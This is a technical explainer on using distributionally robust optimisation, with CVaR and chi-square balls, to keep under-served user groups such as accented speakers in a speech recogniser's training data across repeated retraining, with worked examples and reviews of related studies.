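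Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. All but two said they had changed how they speak to get better results. The researchers chose people who used voice technology at least a few times a month and believed that its errors were due to the way they spoke. These criteria make sense for studying frustration, but they exclude anyone who had already quit.

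Some people change devices instead of leaving. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, describes an experiment in which 32 people, half of them non-native English speakers, did 12 everyday tasks with Google Assistant. The non-native speakers adjusted their pronunciation and speed, and they preferred the phone to the smart speaker, mainly because its screen showed feedback. A team that trained only on smart-speaker recordings would lose their data even though the company kept them as users.

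Some badly served users cannot leave. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) discusses voice-based screening and automated hiring tools that may misinterpret or reject people with atypical speech. An applicant who wants the job has to use the tool, so retention could be close to 100% at any error rate.

### When leaving means going somewhere else

Dean and colleagues analysed competing services and found that each group usually ends up using just one. They also changed what counts as participation, which in their framework can be the fraction of a group's members who use a service, the fraction of their time they spend on it, or the fraction of their tasks they bring to it. They suggest that people might come to use one language model for creative writing and another for homework questions. The framework can also represent people who give up on all the services by including a "null learner",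 an option that never changes.

In the paper's main example of how users move, each round multiplies a group's share at each service by exp(−γR), where R is the group's risk there and γ is its sensitivity to risk, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose a group divides its time equally between two recognisers, with a risk of 0.3 at one and 0.1 at the other, and γ is 1. The worse recogniser's share falls from 50% to 45% after one round and, if neither model changes, to 12% after ten. If the risk stayed at 0.3 for both, the group would remain evenly divided.

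When users have alternatives, whether they leave depends on how much better those alternatives are. A retention function that a developer estimated last year may no longer hold if a competitor has since become better at handling accents. The function may also look reassuringly flat, with badly served users staying about as often as others, because every competitor is equally bad.

Leaving can make the group better off, but only if a better service exists. Metzger and colleagues compared 16 recognisers from a market with many providers, and the accent gap persisted. Dean and colleagues leave open how much data a new service would need to serve a small group well. A developer cannot tell from its own logs whether someone who left found a better recogniser or went back to typing, so it has to ask them or obtain data that covers several services.

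### Estimating the retention function

A developer can start by measuring each user's error in one period and their activity in the next. For a speech recogniser, measuring word error rate requires human transcripts, and a team could pay for these on a random sample of users. Repeated commands and manual corrections are cheaper signals, but they miss anyone who gives up without trying again. Plotting the fraction of users who stay against their earlier error gives a first estimate of the retention function. The stability test uses the slope of this function near the group's current error rate. Averaging the slope over a wide range of error rates can hide a point at which users abruptly start to leave.

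The measurement should follow people from the day they sign up. Suppose 1,000 new users all get the same high error rate. The errors bother half of them, and only 40% of that half stay each month, compared with 95% of the other half. Retention rises from 68% in the first month to 87% in the third because most of the bothered users have left, even though neither the model nor anyone's tolerance has changed. A team that studied only established users would conclude that errors hardly matter.

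People leave, or never join, for many reasons besides errors. In *Smart speakers research*, conducted for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, people without a smart speaker mainly saw no compelling reason to get one, and a few also mentioned privacy or cost. An analyst quoted in the BBC's *Have we fallen out of love with voice assistants?* blamed the limited appeal of voice assistants on privacy concerns, among other factors. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) cites research that links drivers' decisions to stop driving, for the day or for good, to competition, idle time, and licensing and insurance costs. If any of these factors is more common among badly served users, its effect will look like an effect of error in a simple plot.

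Statistical adjustment helps only with factors the developer has recorded, so a randomised release is better. Most developers improve their models regularly and could give each new version to a random half of users first. Suppose the new version cuts the word error rate for speakers with a particular accent from 25% to 20%, and 90.5% of those who receive it stay for the next month, compared with 88% of those still on the old version. Retention then falls by half a point for each additional point of word error. This assumes the new version affects retention only through its errors, so it should not also be faster or have new features.

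The difficulty is that the developer would need about 2,500 speakers with that accent in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that 2.5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new version cut the error rate by only one point, the expected difference would be half a point, and the developer would need about 60,000 speakers per half. An inconclusive result from a small group is therefore weak evidence that its members tolerate errors. Asking people whether they would stay, as Hashimoto and colleagues did for their autocomplete experiment, requires fewer users but measures only what they intend to do.

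Without group labels, the developer can estimate one function for all users, but it may not fit the group that most needs protection. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), based on interviews and design workshops with 16 multicultural users of voice assistants, points out that everyone encounters errors but people experience them differently. A user who takes an error as a sign that the product was never meant for them may leave sooner than average, while one who relies on dictation because of a disability may stay much longer. A small panel of volunteers who have described their own accents and circumstances would let the developer check whether the function is badly wrong for any of them.

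Users who stay may still use the system less, so the developer should measure retention in recordings, which the model learns from, as well as in accounts. If a group keeps 95% of its members but those who remain dictate 20% less, it supplies only 76% as much data for the next round of training. That 24% loss of data is nearly five times the 5% loss of accounts. The loss may be larger still for difficult material, if people keep setting timers by voice but type their messages. Comparing usage by task would show this.

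Counting recordings still misses changes in how people speak. The developer could ask some of the volunteers to record themselves talking to a friend, then compare the error rates on those recordings and on their ordinary commands. If the error rate is much higher for the conversations, even after allowing for casual speech being harder to transcribe for everyone, the group may still appear in the user counts while its normal speech disappears from the training data.

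## Choosing a robust objective and setting its radius

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) protects unlabelled groups above a chosen size by scoring each model on the allowed reweighting of the training examples that gives it the highest loss. The developer must decide how far the weights may move. A tight limit may leave a small group unprotected, but if the limit is too loose, training concentrates on a few difficult examples that may be unrelated to any neglected group.

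### Two ways to limit the weights

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q another distribution over the same examples. The *density ratio* w = dQ/dP is the weight of an example under Q relative to its weight under P. An example with w = 3 counts as if it appeared three times. The ratios cannot be negative and must average 1, so raising some of them means lowering others.

The *robust risk* of a model is the highest expected loss over all the distributions that the method allows:

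R_dro = max over allowed Q of E_Q[loss] = max over allowed Q of E_P[w × loss].

The developer then looks for the model with the lowest robust risk.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) allows any Q with w ≤ 1/a, for a chosen fraction a. If a is 0.2, the largest allowed weight is 5, and the worst allowed Q gives that weight to the 20% of examples with the highest loss and 0 to the rest. The robust risk is then the mean loss of that 20%. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, notes that CVaR is common in finance, where a model has to perform well when the market is at its lowest.

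*Chi-square DRO* limits the weights collectively. The chi-square divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²],

which is the variance of the weights. The method allows any Q whose divergence is at most the radius r. These distributions form a "ball" around P. A few examples can have very large weights, as long as the variance stays within the limit.

### Why the set contains every group above the minimum size

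Suppose that group k makes up a share αₖ of the data, and that αₖ is at least a. The training distribution is then a mixture,

P = αₖPₖ + (1 − αₖ)P_rest,

where Pₖ is the distribution of the group's own examples. The last term cannot be negative, so αₖPₖ is never larger than P. The density ratio of Pₖ to P is therefore at most 1/αₖ, which is at most 1/a. This makes Pₖ one of the distributions that CVaR allows. Since the robust risk is the maximum over all of them, it is at least as high as the group's risk.

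The argument doesn't depend on who is in the group, so it applies at the same time to speakers with a particular accent, people over 70 and users with cheap microphones, even if these groups overlap and nobody has thought of them.

CVaR is also the lowest bound derivable from the minimum share alone. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* that if Q ranges over all distributions that could make up a given share of P, the worst-case risk is exactly CVaR. CVaR at 20%, for example, is the highest risk that any group with at least 20% of the data could have. A tighter bound would need further assumptions about which sets of examples can count as a group.

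The chi-square ball needs one more step. Because the weights average 1, the divergence equals E_P[w²] − 1. For a group with a share of at least a, w ≤ 1/a, so w² ≤ w/a and E_P[w²] ≤ 1/a. Hence

D(Pₖ‖P) ≤ 1/a − 1.

A ball with this radius contains every group whose share of the data is at least a. It also contains the CVaR set, so the chi-square risk is at least as high as CVaR.

### Why a radius of 4 is enough for a 20% group

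For a = 0.2, this derivation gives a radius of 4. Hashimoto and colleagues use (1/a − 1)², which is 16. For every example, their proof replaces (w − 1)² with its largest possible value, which occurs at a weight of 5. But the weights average 1, so at most a fifth of the examples can have that weight.

No radius below 4 covers every group that makes up 20% of the examples. If a group's recordings could not have come from anyone else, its distribution gives a weight of 5 to its own 20% of the examples and 0 to the other 80%, so its divergence is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4.

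Published work supports both halves of this result. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show that a density ratio of at most 1/a implies a chi-square divergence of at most 1/a − 1, although they use this to limit the noise in training gradients rather than to set a radius. An inequality in the proofs of *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) implies the other half, that a distribution confined to outcomes with total probability m can lie in the ball only if the radius is at least 1/m − 1.

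The larger radius has persisted, however. Zhai still lists the squared form, adjusted for a different definition of the divergence.

For groups with more than half of the data, the squared formula gives too small a radius. A group with 80% of the data may need a radius of 0.25, but the formula gives 0.0625. This rarely matters, because the smallest of two or more separate groups cannot exceed half of the data.

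### The dual form and its constant

Searching over all distributions in the ball sounds difficult, but the problem reduces to choosing a single number, the threshold η. Write (x)₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any η and any allowed Q,

E_Q[loss] = η + E_P[w(loss − η)] ≤ η + E_P[w(loss − η)₊].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term to √E_P[w²] × √E_P[(loss − η)₊²]. Since E_P[w²] is at most 1 + r,

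R_dro ≤ √(1 + r) × √E_P[(loss − η)₊²] + η.

This holds for every η, and the minimum of the right side over η equals the robust risk. The right side is the *dual form* of the problem.

Examples with a loss below η contribute nothing to the average, and those above it contribute the square of their excess. With η = 0.5, a recording with a loss of 0.9 has an excess of 0.4, and one with a loss of 0.6 has an excess of 0.1, so the first contributes sixteen times as much. It has four times the weight in the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, because the worst-case weights are proportional to the excess itself.

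The dual form of CVaR is similar but has no square:

CVaR = min over η of { (1/a) × E_P[(loss − η)₊] + η }.

Here the best η is the loss that a fraction a of the examples exceed, and every example above it has the same weight in the gradient.

The constant √(1 + r) differs from the one in the 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, which is √(2(1/a − 1)² + 1). For a = 0.2, the paper's constant is √33, or about 5.74. With a radius of 1/a − 1, √(1 + r) equals 1/√a, or about 2.24. Even with the paper's radius of 16, it would be √17, or about 4.12.

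The extra factor of 2 probably comes from mixing two conventions. Levy and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, as does Zhai, and derive the constant √(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the radius. Hashimoto and colleagues omit the ½, so their constant should be √(1 + r). *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, uses a constant of this form for its chi-square set.

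Neither discrepancy invalidates the guarantee for minority groups, because a larger radius or constant only raises the bound. It does mean that a developer who copies the printed formula trains with an effective radius of 32 instead of 4. A ball of radius r allows all the weight to fall on as little as 1/(1 + r) of the data, so the method ends up guarding against much smaller groups than the developer intended:

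| Smallest share to protect | Radius needed | Squared radius | Share reached with squared radius | Share reached with printed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 361 | 0.28% | 0.14% |

Someone might welcome the extra protection, but they should choose it deliberately, by lowering a.

### When the bound is exact

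The recogniser from the first section gives 80% of users a loss of 0.1 and the other 20% a loss of 0.9. CVaR at 20% averages the losses of the worst-off fifth, who are exactly the minority, so it equals 0.9. Chi-square DRO with a radius of 4 also gives 0.9, because that radius allows all the weight to fall on the minority. In both cases the robust risk equals the worst-group risk and can be computed without group labels.

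A larger radius would make no difference in this case, because nobody has a loss above 0.9. It matters once losses vary within the minority. Suppose that the majority still has a loss of 0.1, but three quarters of the minority have a loss of 0.6 and one quarter have a loss of 1.0. The minority's risk is 0.7. The objectives then give these values and divide their weight as follows:

| Objective | Value | Weight on the 5% with loss 1.0 | Weight on the 15% with loss 0.6 | Weight on the majority |
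|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.22 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.70 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Chi-square, radius 4 | 0.72 | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Chi-square, radius 16 | 0.97 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Chi-square, printed constant | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a radius of 4, the bound is close to the minority's actual risk and most of the group influences training, whereas with the printed constant only the quarter of the group with the highest loss influences it.

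Robust training also substantially changes the result in the earlier median example, where average-loss training favours the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues show that when the minority makes up 10% of the data, chi-square DRO returns a value near 0, about equally far from both groups.

### When the bound is loose

Suppose a quarter of the majority has a loss of 1, the rest of the majority has a loss of 0, and everyone in the 20% minority has a loss of 0.5. The majority's risk is 0.25 and the minority's is 0.5, so the worst-group risk is 0.5.

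CVaR at 20% is 1.0 and gives the minority no weight, because the worst-off fifth of all users consists entirely of a quarter of the majority. Chi-square DRO with a radius of 4 also gives 1.0 and puts no weight on the minority.

Training could therefore make the minority worse off. For example, a change to the model might cut the loss of the badly served majority users from 1 to 0.8 and raise the minority's loss from 0.5 to 0.7. Robust training would make this change because CVaR falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The average loss would stay at 0.3, but the worst-group risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

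Whether this is a failure depends on who those majority users are. If they all dictate in moving cars, they are a neglected group of the required size with the highest loss, so it is reasonable to serve them first. If they have nothing in common and each happened to have one bad recording, the method is giving extra weight to random variation. The tail may also consist of mislabelled data, and Zhai blames such outliers for a case in which both robust objectives did worse than average-loss training. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

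Averaging each user's losses before applying the robust objective can reduce the variation within groups. Suppose the majority's losses of 1 are spread evenly, so that every majority user has one bad recording in four. Each of them then has an average loss of 0.25, each minority user has 0.5, and CVaR at 20% of users is exactly 0.5. The proof also holds for users. The averages will still be noisy for people who have made only a few recordings, and averaging cannot help if each person contributes a single example.

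Robust training also needs a graded loss, such as the logistic loss, which is higher for confident mistakes than for near misses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a classifier that is wrong on 6% of examples has a CVaR at 20% of 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, whoever receives the wrong answers. Chi-square DRO with this loss also depends only on the overall error rate, so both objectives have the same value for a fair model and an unfair one with equal accuracy. Hashimoto and colleagues cite work by Hu and others on this problem.

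### Training the model

Hashimoto and colleagues describe two procedures. The first searches over the threshold:

1. Choose a and set the constant to 1/√a.
2. Pick a value of η and train the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)₊². This needs only a small change to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using small random batches of examples. Examples below η have no effect, and the others have a weight proportional to their excess.
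3. Use the trained model's losses to compute the dual form, 1/√a × √E_P[(loss − η)₊²] + η.
4. Repeat with other values of η and keep the model with the lowest result.

If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the result in step 3 is a convex function of η, so a binary search finds the best value. For neural networks, η becomes another setting to tune. The bound holds even if the search is incomplete, because every η gives an upper limit on the robust risk. These inequalities concern the distribution P, so the developer should compute the final bound on held-out data rather than on the training examples.

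The second procedure alternates between computing the worst-case weights for the current model and refitting the model to the reweighted data, until neither changes. This suits models that are quick to refit, such as a weighted mean. The weights should change gradually, because full steps can overshoot. In the mean-estimation example, putting all the weight on the group at +1 moves the model to +1. The group at −1 is then the worst-off, so the next full step moves the model to −1. Hashimoto and colleagues use a solver that adjusts the weights by gradient steps.

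Levy and colleagues warn that training is unstable when stochastic gradient descent updates everything together, including the multipliers that enforce the chi-square limit. They cite an earlier report that this approach failed to converge. Keeping η fixed while the model trains avoids the problem, because the objective is then an ordinary average over examples.

A further option is to find the worst-case weights separately within each batch. For CVaR at 20%, this means computing the losses of, say, 100 examples and training on the worst 20. For chi-square DRO, Zhai's algorithm sorts the losses in each batch, finds the best η for that batch and then takes one gradient step. (The algorithm also has a setting for discarding suspected outliers, which the developer can leave at zero.)

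Computing the robust risk on batches underestimates it on average. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, some batches contain too few minority examples to fill the worst fifth. The true robust risk is 0.9, but the average estimate is about 0.71 with batches of 10 and about 0.84 with batches of 100. Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall for CVaR shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√(an), where n is the batch size.

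In their experiments, which trained linear models to recognise digits and classify ImageNet photographs, the resulting error was negligible even with batches of 10. A batch estimate can be too low and still favour the right model. Their batch-based methods also needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that used the full dataset at each step. In the worst case, the number of computations for CVaR grows in proportion to 1/a, so protecting groups half as large takes about twice as many computations.

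CVaR gives a tighter bound than chi-square DRO and is easier to explain to whoever has to approve the system. Chi-square DRO weights examples gradually rather than cutting them off at a threshold. Hashimoto and colleagues chose it because it is easy to optimise and performed better in their experiments than similar objectives. With the corrected radius, the two bounds should often be close, so a developer can reasonably try both.

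### Choosing the smallest group to protect

If the size of the smallest group is unknown, the developer cannot calculate the right value of a and has to decide how small a group to commit to protecting. Outside information can help, such as census figures for the regions where a speech recogniser is sold. The current user base is a poor guide by itself, because badly served users may already have left. Setting a below the group's expected share is also wise, since a group that shrinks between rounds of retraining can fall below the limit.

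The share has to be in the same units as the training data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, but each member records half as much as other people. The group then supplies only 2.6% of the recordings, so a value of 0.05 would not cover it. Averaging each user's losses first would remove this problem.

If a group's share s is somewhat smaller than a, the group still has partial protection. When losses cannot be negative, its risk is at most a/s times the CVaR. For example, if a is 0.2 and the CVaR is 0.3, the risk of a 15% group cannot exceed 0.4. For a 5% group the limit is 1.2, which gives no protection if the highest possible loss is 1.

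If a is very small, CVaR depends on too few examples. With 10,000 training examples, CVaR at 5% depends on the worst 500, and CVaR at 0.1% depends on the worst 10. At 0.01% or below, it is the highest loss in the dataset. The bound also becomes looser as a falls, because unrelated difficult cases can more easily fill a smaller fraction.

A developer can train models for several CVaR fractions, such as 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%, then compare each model's average loss and its CVaR at all of these fractions on held-out data. If a model trained for 5% has nearly the same average loss as one trained for 20% and has lower CVaR at the smaller fractions, the developer has little reason to prefer the 20% model. If the average loss rises sharply between 10% and 5%, the developer can inspect the examples that have gained weight and judge whether they look like neglected users or noise.

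Choosing *a* by average validation loss would favour the model that protects minority groups least. Chen and colleagues also discuss choosing a tolerance level by validation when no deployment data are available, though for a different set of distributions. How well any such choice works depends on whether the validation measure reflects the groups the training is meant to protect.

A developer who tunes η directly can work out afterwards which share it corresponds to. For a given model, η is the best threshold in the dual form when

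a = (E_P[(loss − η)₊])² / E_P[(loss − η)₊²].

If 20% of examples exceed the threshold by the same amount, the formula gives 20%. If their excesses vary, the result is smaller.

The share can change as the data change, even if η stays the same. In a simulated classification task, Hashimoto and colleagues trained with η = 0.95, which they had calculated for a = 0.2. Accuracy on the minority group stayed at 75% even when the group made up 1% of the data. The fixed threshold may partly explain this, because if only minority examples have losses above it, they supply all the gradient, however few there are. Hashimoto and colleagues also report that other values of a below 0.5 made no qualitative difference. The task was simple, with two groups and a linear classifier, so this is weak evidence that the choice of a matters as little in other settings.

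### Group DRO, for developers with labels

If every training example has a group label, the developer can minimise the worst-group risk directly. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, describe the standard method, called *group DRO*, before extending it. The allowed distributions are all mixtures of the known groups, and the objective is

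min over models of max over q of (q₁R₁ + … + q_K R_K),

where the group weights q₁, …, q_K are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the maximum is simply the worst-group risk.

At each training step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by exp(step size × group loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model with a gradient step on the weighted loss. In the loose case above, the majority's risk is 0.25 and the minority's is 0.5. If the weights start at the groups' shares of 80% and 20%, and the step size is 1, the minority's weight rises to 24% after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 75% after ten steps.

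Group DRO would reject the change that raised the minority's loss from 0.5 to 0.7. But it gives the badly served majority users no special treatment, because it uses only the majority's average loss. It would therefore miss them even if they were a neglected group that nobody had labelled.

Group labels do not guarantee a good estimate of a group's risk. A small group may have too few examples to represent its members, or its members may change after the developer collects the data. Konti and colleagues address this by letting the mixture of groups vary and letting each group's distribution vary within its own ball.

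A developer who has labels for accents but not for age or equipment could use a similar combination, computing CVaR within each accent group and minimising the largest value. With a = 0.2, this would protect any fifth of an accent group. If an accent made up 5% of the data, the smallest protected group within it would be 1% of all examples. Protecting a group that small without labels would require CVaR at 1% over the whole dataset, where difficult recordings from the majority could easily take up all the weight.

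## Keeping groups present over repeated rounds

The single-round guarantee stops covering a group if enough members leave before the next retraining to push it below the minimum share. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore worked out how well a model must serve a group to keep it above that share for another round. If the model meets this condition at every retraining, the group stays protected indefinitely.

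### From one round to the next

Their Proposition 4 uses the earlier rule for user numbers, in which a group's next size is the members it keeps plus its new arrivals. Let a be the smallest share to protect, s the group's share of all new arrivals, and ν_max a ceiling on every group's retention. A group whose share is above a will stay above a if its retention is at least

1 − (1 − ν_max) × s/a.

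The group's share of arrivals must also exceed a, and the total number of users must be at most the number of arrivals per round divided by 1 − ν_max. A service that has grown at a steady rate since its first sign-ups always meets this last requirement, but one whose arrivals have recently fallen sharply may not.

Suppose that a group supplies 20% of arrivals, the developer wants to keep it above 10% of users, and no group's retention exceeds 0.9. A retention of at least 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 is then enough for the group. For example, a service might have 1,000 arrivals a round and 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 belong to the group. At a retention of 0.8, the group keeps 800 members and gains 200, so its size stays at 1,000. The other 9,000 users shrink to 8,900 even at the highest allowed retention. The group's share therefore rises to 10.1%, and over many rounds it approaches 11.1%. With a retention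 of 0.7, it would instead fall towards 7.7%.

The retention function converts the required retention into a limit on risk. If retention is 1 − R, for example, a required retention of 0.8 limits the risk R to 0.2. The robust risk is at least as high as the group's risk, so a robust risk of 0.2 or less keeps the group above 10%. The bound then applies to the group again in the next round.

A lower minimum share is easier to maintain but requires a larger radius. For the same group and the same ceiling of 0.9, the requirements are:

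| Smallest share to protect | Retention the group needs | Chi-square radius |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 19 |
| 2% | 0 | 49 |

New arrivals alone are enough to maintain a 2% share, even if every existing member leaves. But a larger radius can only raise a model's robust risk, so the looser limit may be no easier to meet.

### Why the guarantee is conditional

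DRO finds the model with the lowest robust risk, but that risk may still be too high. Suppose the best available recogniser has a loss of 0.5 for the minority and 0.1 for everyone else, and retention is again 1 − R. If the minority makes up 200 of the 1,000 arrivals each round, it settles at 400 users out of 8,400, or 4.8%. A radius chosen for groups of 10% no longer covers it. The developer would need a better model or more data from the group, because reweighting the existing data cannot help.

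The condition also depends on how well the model serves everyone else. With the first section's recogniser that has a loss of 0.3 for everyone, every group's retention is 0.7. That is enough for the minority, even though it is below the 0.8 calculated above, because the ceiling has also dropped to about 0.7 and the minority now needs a retention of only about 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. Its share of users will match its share of arrivals, although many people from both groups leave.

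Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to verify in practice. The developer can estimate the robust risk from held-out data without knowing anyone's group, but the other quantities are harder to obtain because they include the retention function and arrival share of an unlabelled group. Failing to meet the condition also does not prove that a group will shrink, since unrelated difficult examples can push the robust risk well above any group's actual risk.

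The rule for user numbers also treats a group's members as interchangeable. If the speakers with the strongest accents leave first, newcomers with milder accents could keep the group's share steady while the recogniser loses the people it serves worst.

### Two groups that pull in opposite directions

Robust training can reverse an imbalance between groups, such as those at −1 and +1 in the mean-estimation example. Suppose the group at +1 has grown to 60% of users. Average-loss training moves the estimate from 0 to the mean, 0.2, which lowers the larger group's risk from 1 to 0.64 and raises the smaller group's from 1 to 1.44.

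DRO can shift weight towards the smaller group. The chi-square divergence of an even split from the actual 60/40 split is

(0.5 − 0.6)²/0.6 + (0.5 − 0.4)²/0.4 ≈ 0.042.

With a radius of at least 0.042, DRO keeps the estimate at 0, because if the estimate moved towards either group, the worst-case distribution could put at least half of its weight on the other group, and the robust risk would rise. A radius of 0.01 is too small for this and lets the estimate move about halfway, to 0.1. The usual radius for protecting a 40% group is 1.5, which would hold the estimate at 0 until the smaller group fell to about 11% of users.

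In an example with about 3,160 initial users, each group keeps a fraction exp(−R) of its members per round, where R is the group's risk, and gains 1,000 new ones. Two rounds of average-loss training reduce the smaller group's share from 40% to 38.5%. Two rounds of DRO raise it to 48.6%, because both groups have the same risk and lose the same fraction of their members. DRO raises the average loss on the original 60/40 mix from 0.96 to 1. It also serves neither group well, and 63% of each leaves every round.

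Hashimoto and colleagues found the same contrast with three groups at the corners of a triangle, using a loss based on the distance between the estimate and the user's value. One group dominated in every stable outcome under average loss, whereas the only stable outcome under DRO was an equal mix.

### A simulated classifier

Their main simulation classified points in a plane. One straight boundary classifies both groups accurately, but the best boundary for one group alone classifies only half of the other correctly. Each group gained 1,000 users per round, and the fraction of its users who left equalled the classifier's error rate for that group. The researchers retrained a logistic regression model every round, using either average loss or DRO.

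In the first section's example, where two similar groups drift apart by chance, training on average loss made the minority group's accuracy fall rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, accuracy remained stable at about 0.8.

This experiment clearly shows that the loop can occur and that DRO can stop it, but the researchers designed the task to have both a fair solution and a strong conflict between the groups. The simulated users also followed the retention rule assumed in the theory. Average-loss training looked safe for hundreds of rounds, so a short test of a real system could miss the problem.

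### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text autocomplete with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard American English. For each training method, they built five systems, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. All ten were bigram models, which predict the next word from the current one.

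Each worker retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups, using an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the systems. Workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The study assigned 50 workers to each combination of system and tweet type, giving 1,000 survey responses.

The researchers fitted curves through the answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mix of users, then used them to simulate later rounds. Median minority satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO and 3.7 with average loss, and minority retention was 0.85 with DRO and 0.7 with average loss. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell only slightly. If two groups gain the same number of new users each round, a group with a retention of 0.85 eventually has twice as many members as one with a retention of 0.7.

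Nobody in this study left a service or returned to a retrained one, so the simulation shows what would happen if people behaved as they said they would. The study grouped workers only by the type of tweet they had to retype, which means someone could represent African-American English without ever using it. The question about future use concerned the workers' own writing, which might have little in common with those tweets.

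The published satisfaction score only loosely measures what workers thought of the suggestions. It comes from a question about how happy they were with the whole task, which also involved clicking out each tweet with a mouse. The survey also asked about the suggestions directly, but the researchers used that question only to check the quality of responses.

The samples were also small. With 50 workers in each group, a single comparison between retention rates of 70% and 85% would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The fitted curves combine answers from five mixes, which makes the result somewhat stronger. The result is still good evidence that robust training can change how people rate a system, but much weaker evidence about what happens over many rounds.

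### Models that change their own data

Researchers have since studied retraining as part of *performative prediction*, the theory of models whose deployment changes later data. Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results from deploying model θ. A model θ is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk on D(θ), so retraining on the new data would return the same model. A stable model need not be *performatively optimal*, which would require it to have the lowest risk when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

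*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) extended this theory to repeated DRO. It started from a theorem by Perdomo and others that repeated average-loss training converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ and β describe the shape of the loss, as in the earlier guarantee for repeated retraining, but ε limits only how far the data move when the model changes.

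For repeated DRO, the condition becomes

ωε < γ/β,

where γ and β now describe the robust objective, and ω limits how far its worst-case distribution moves relative to the data. The distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a factor of ωεβ/γ each round. With ε = 0.2, β/γ = 2 and ω = 1.5, the factor is 0.6, so less than 1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If ω were 3, the factor would be 1.2 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

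This condition may be harder to check than the one for average loss. The robust objective may not be smooth even when the loss is, because the worst-case weights can jump from one set of examples to another as the data change. Peet-Pare and colleagues leave open when their assumptions hold.

Their theorem also does not guarantee that the stable model is fair. DRO can increase the weight of a group's examples only if the data contain some, so a model can be stable after a group has disappeared. The basic framework also does not fit departing users exactly, because next round's users depend on the current users as well as on the model. Peet-Pare and colleagues place the 2018 work outside the framework, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists it as a special case of performative prediction.

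### What repeated DRO did in later experiments

Peet-Pare and colleagues tested repeated DRO on artificial data with 80% of people in group A and 20% in group B. No linear classifier could serve both groups perfectly. After each round, people adjusted five of their ten features to get a better result from the classifier, as applicants might do when they learn what a college looks for. After 30 rounds with the smallest adjustments, the accuracies were:

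| Training objective | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| DRO | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

Average-loss training was little better than guessing for group B. DRO nearly equalised the two groups' accuracies, but it lowered group A's by about 21 percentage points and raised group B's by 13. The difference between the methods remained large when people adjusted their features more.

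However, nobody could leave, so the group shares stayed at 80% and 20% throughout. The experiment shows that DRO can keep serving a minority as people adapt to the model, but it does not test whether DRO keeps the minority present. Only DRO with the smallest adjustments strictly converged. The other models with small or moderate adjustments, including all those trained on average loss, kept moving within a small range.

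DRO can also make retraining less stable when it protects a group whose response amplifies the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a single number. After each round, the majority's mean moves to half of the prediction and the minority's mean moves to twice the prediction. Average-loss training gives the majority 80% of the weight, so each round multiplies the prediction by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and it shrinks towards zero. DRO sets the prediction to the midpoint between the two means, so each round multiplies it by 1.25, and it grows without limit.

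The strength of the protection may also need to change as the groups' proportions change. In a separate test with a single round of training, Peet-Pare and colleagues chose the DRO threshold η to give similar accuracy for both groups in an 80/20 population. In a 60/40 population, the same threshold gave 66.5% accuracy for the majority and 86.9% for the minority. If robust training brings a group back, keeping the old threshold could eventually leave the larger group worse off.

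### Guarding against a wrong forecast of users' behaviour

Repeated DRO retrains on new data after users respond to the deployed model. A developer could instead predict their response before deployment, but the prediction might be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts with the developer's best estimate of D(θ) for each possible model and allows the true response to differ from it by up to a set amount. It then chooses the model with the lowest risk under the worst allowed response.

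For a speech recogniser, the uncertain quantity might be how many people leave for each additional point of word error. The developer could plan for a range of plausible rates rather than a single estimate. This protects against errors in the assumed retention function, whereas the DRO discussed so far protects groups that count for little in the average loss.

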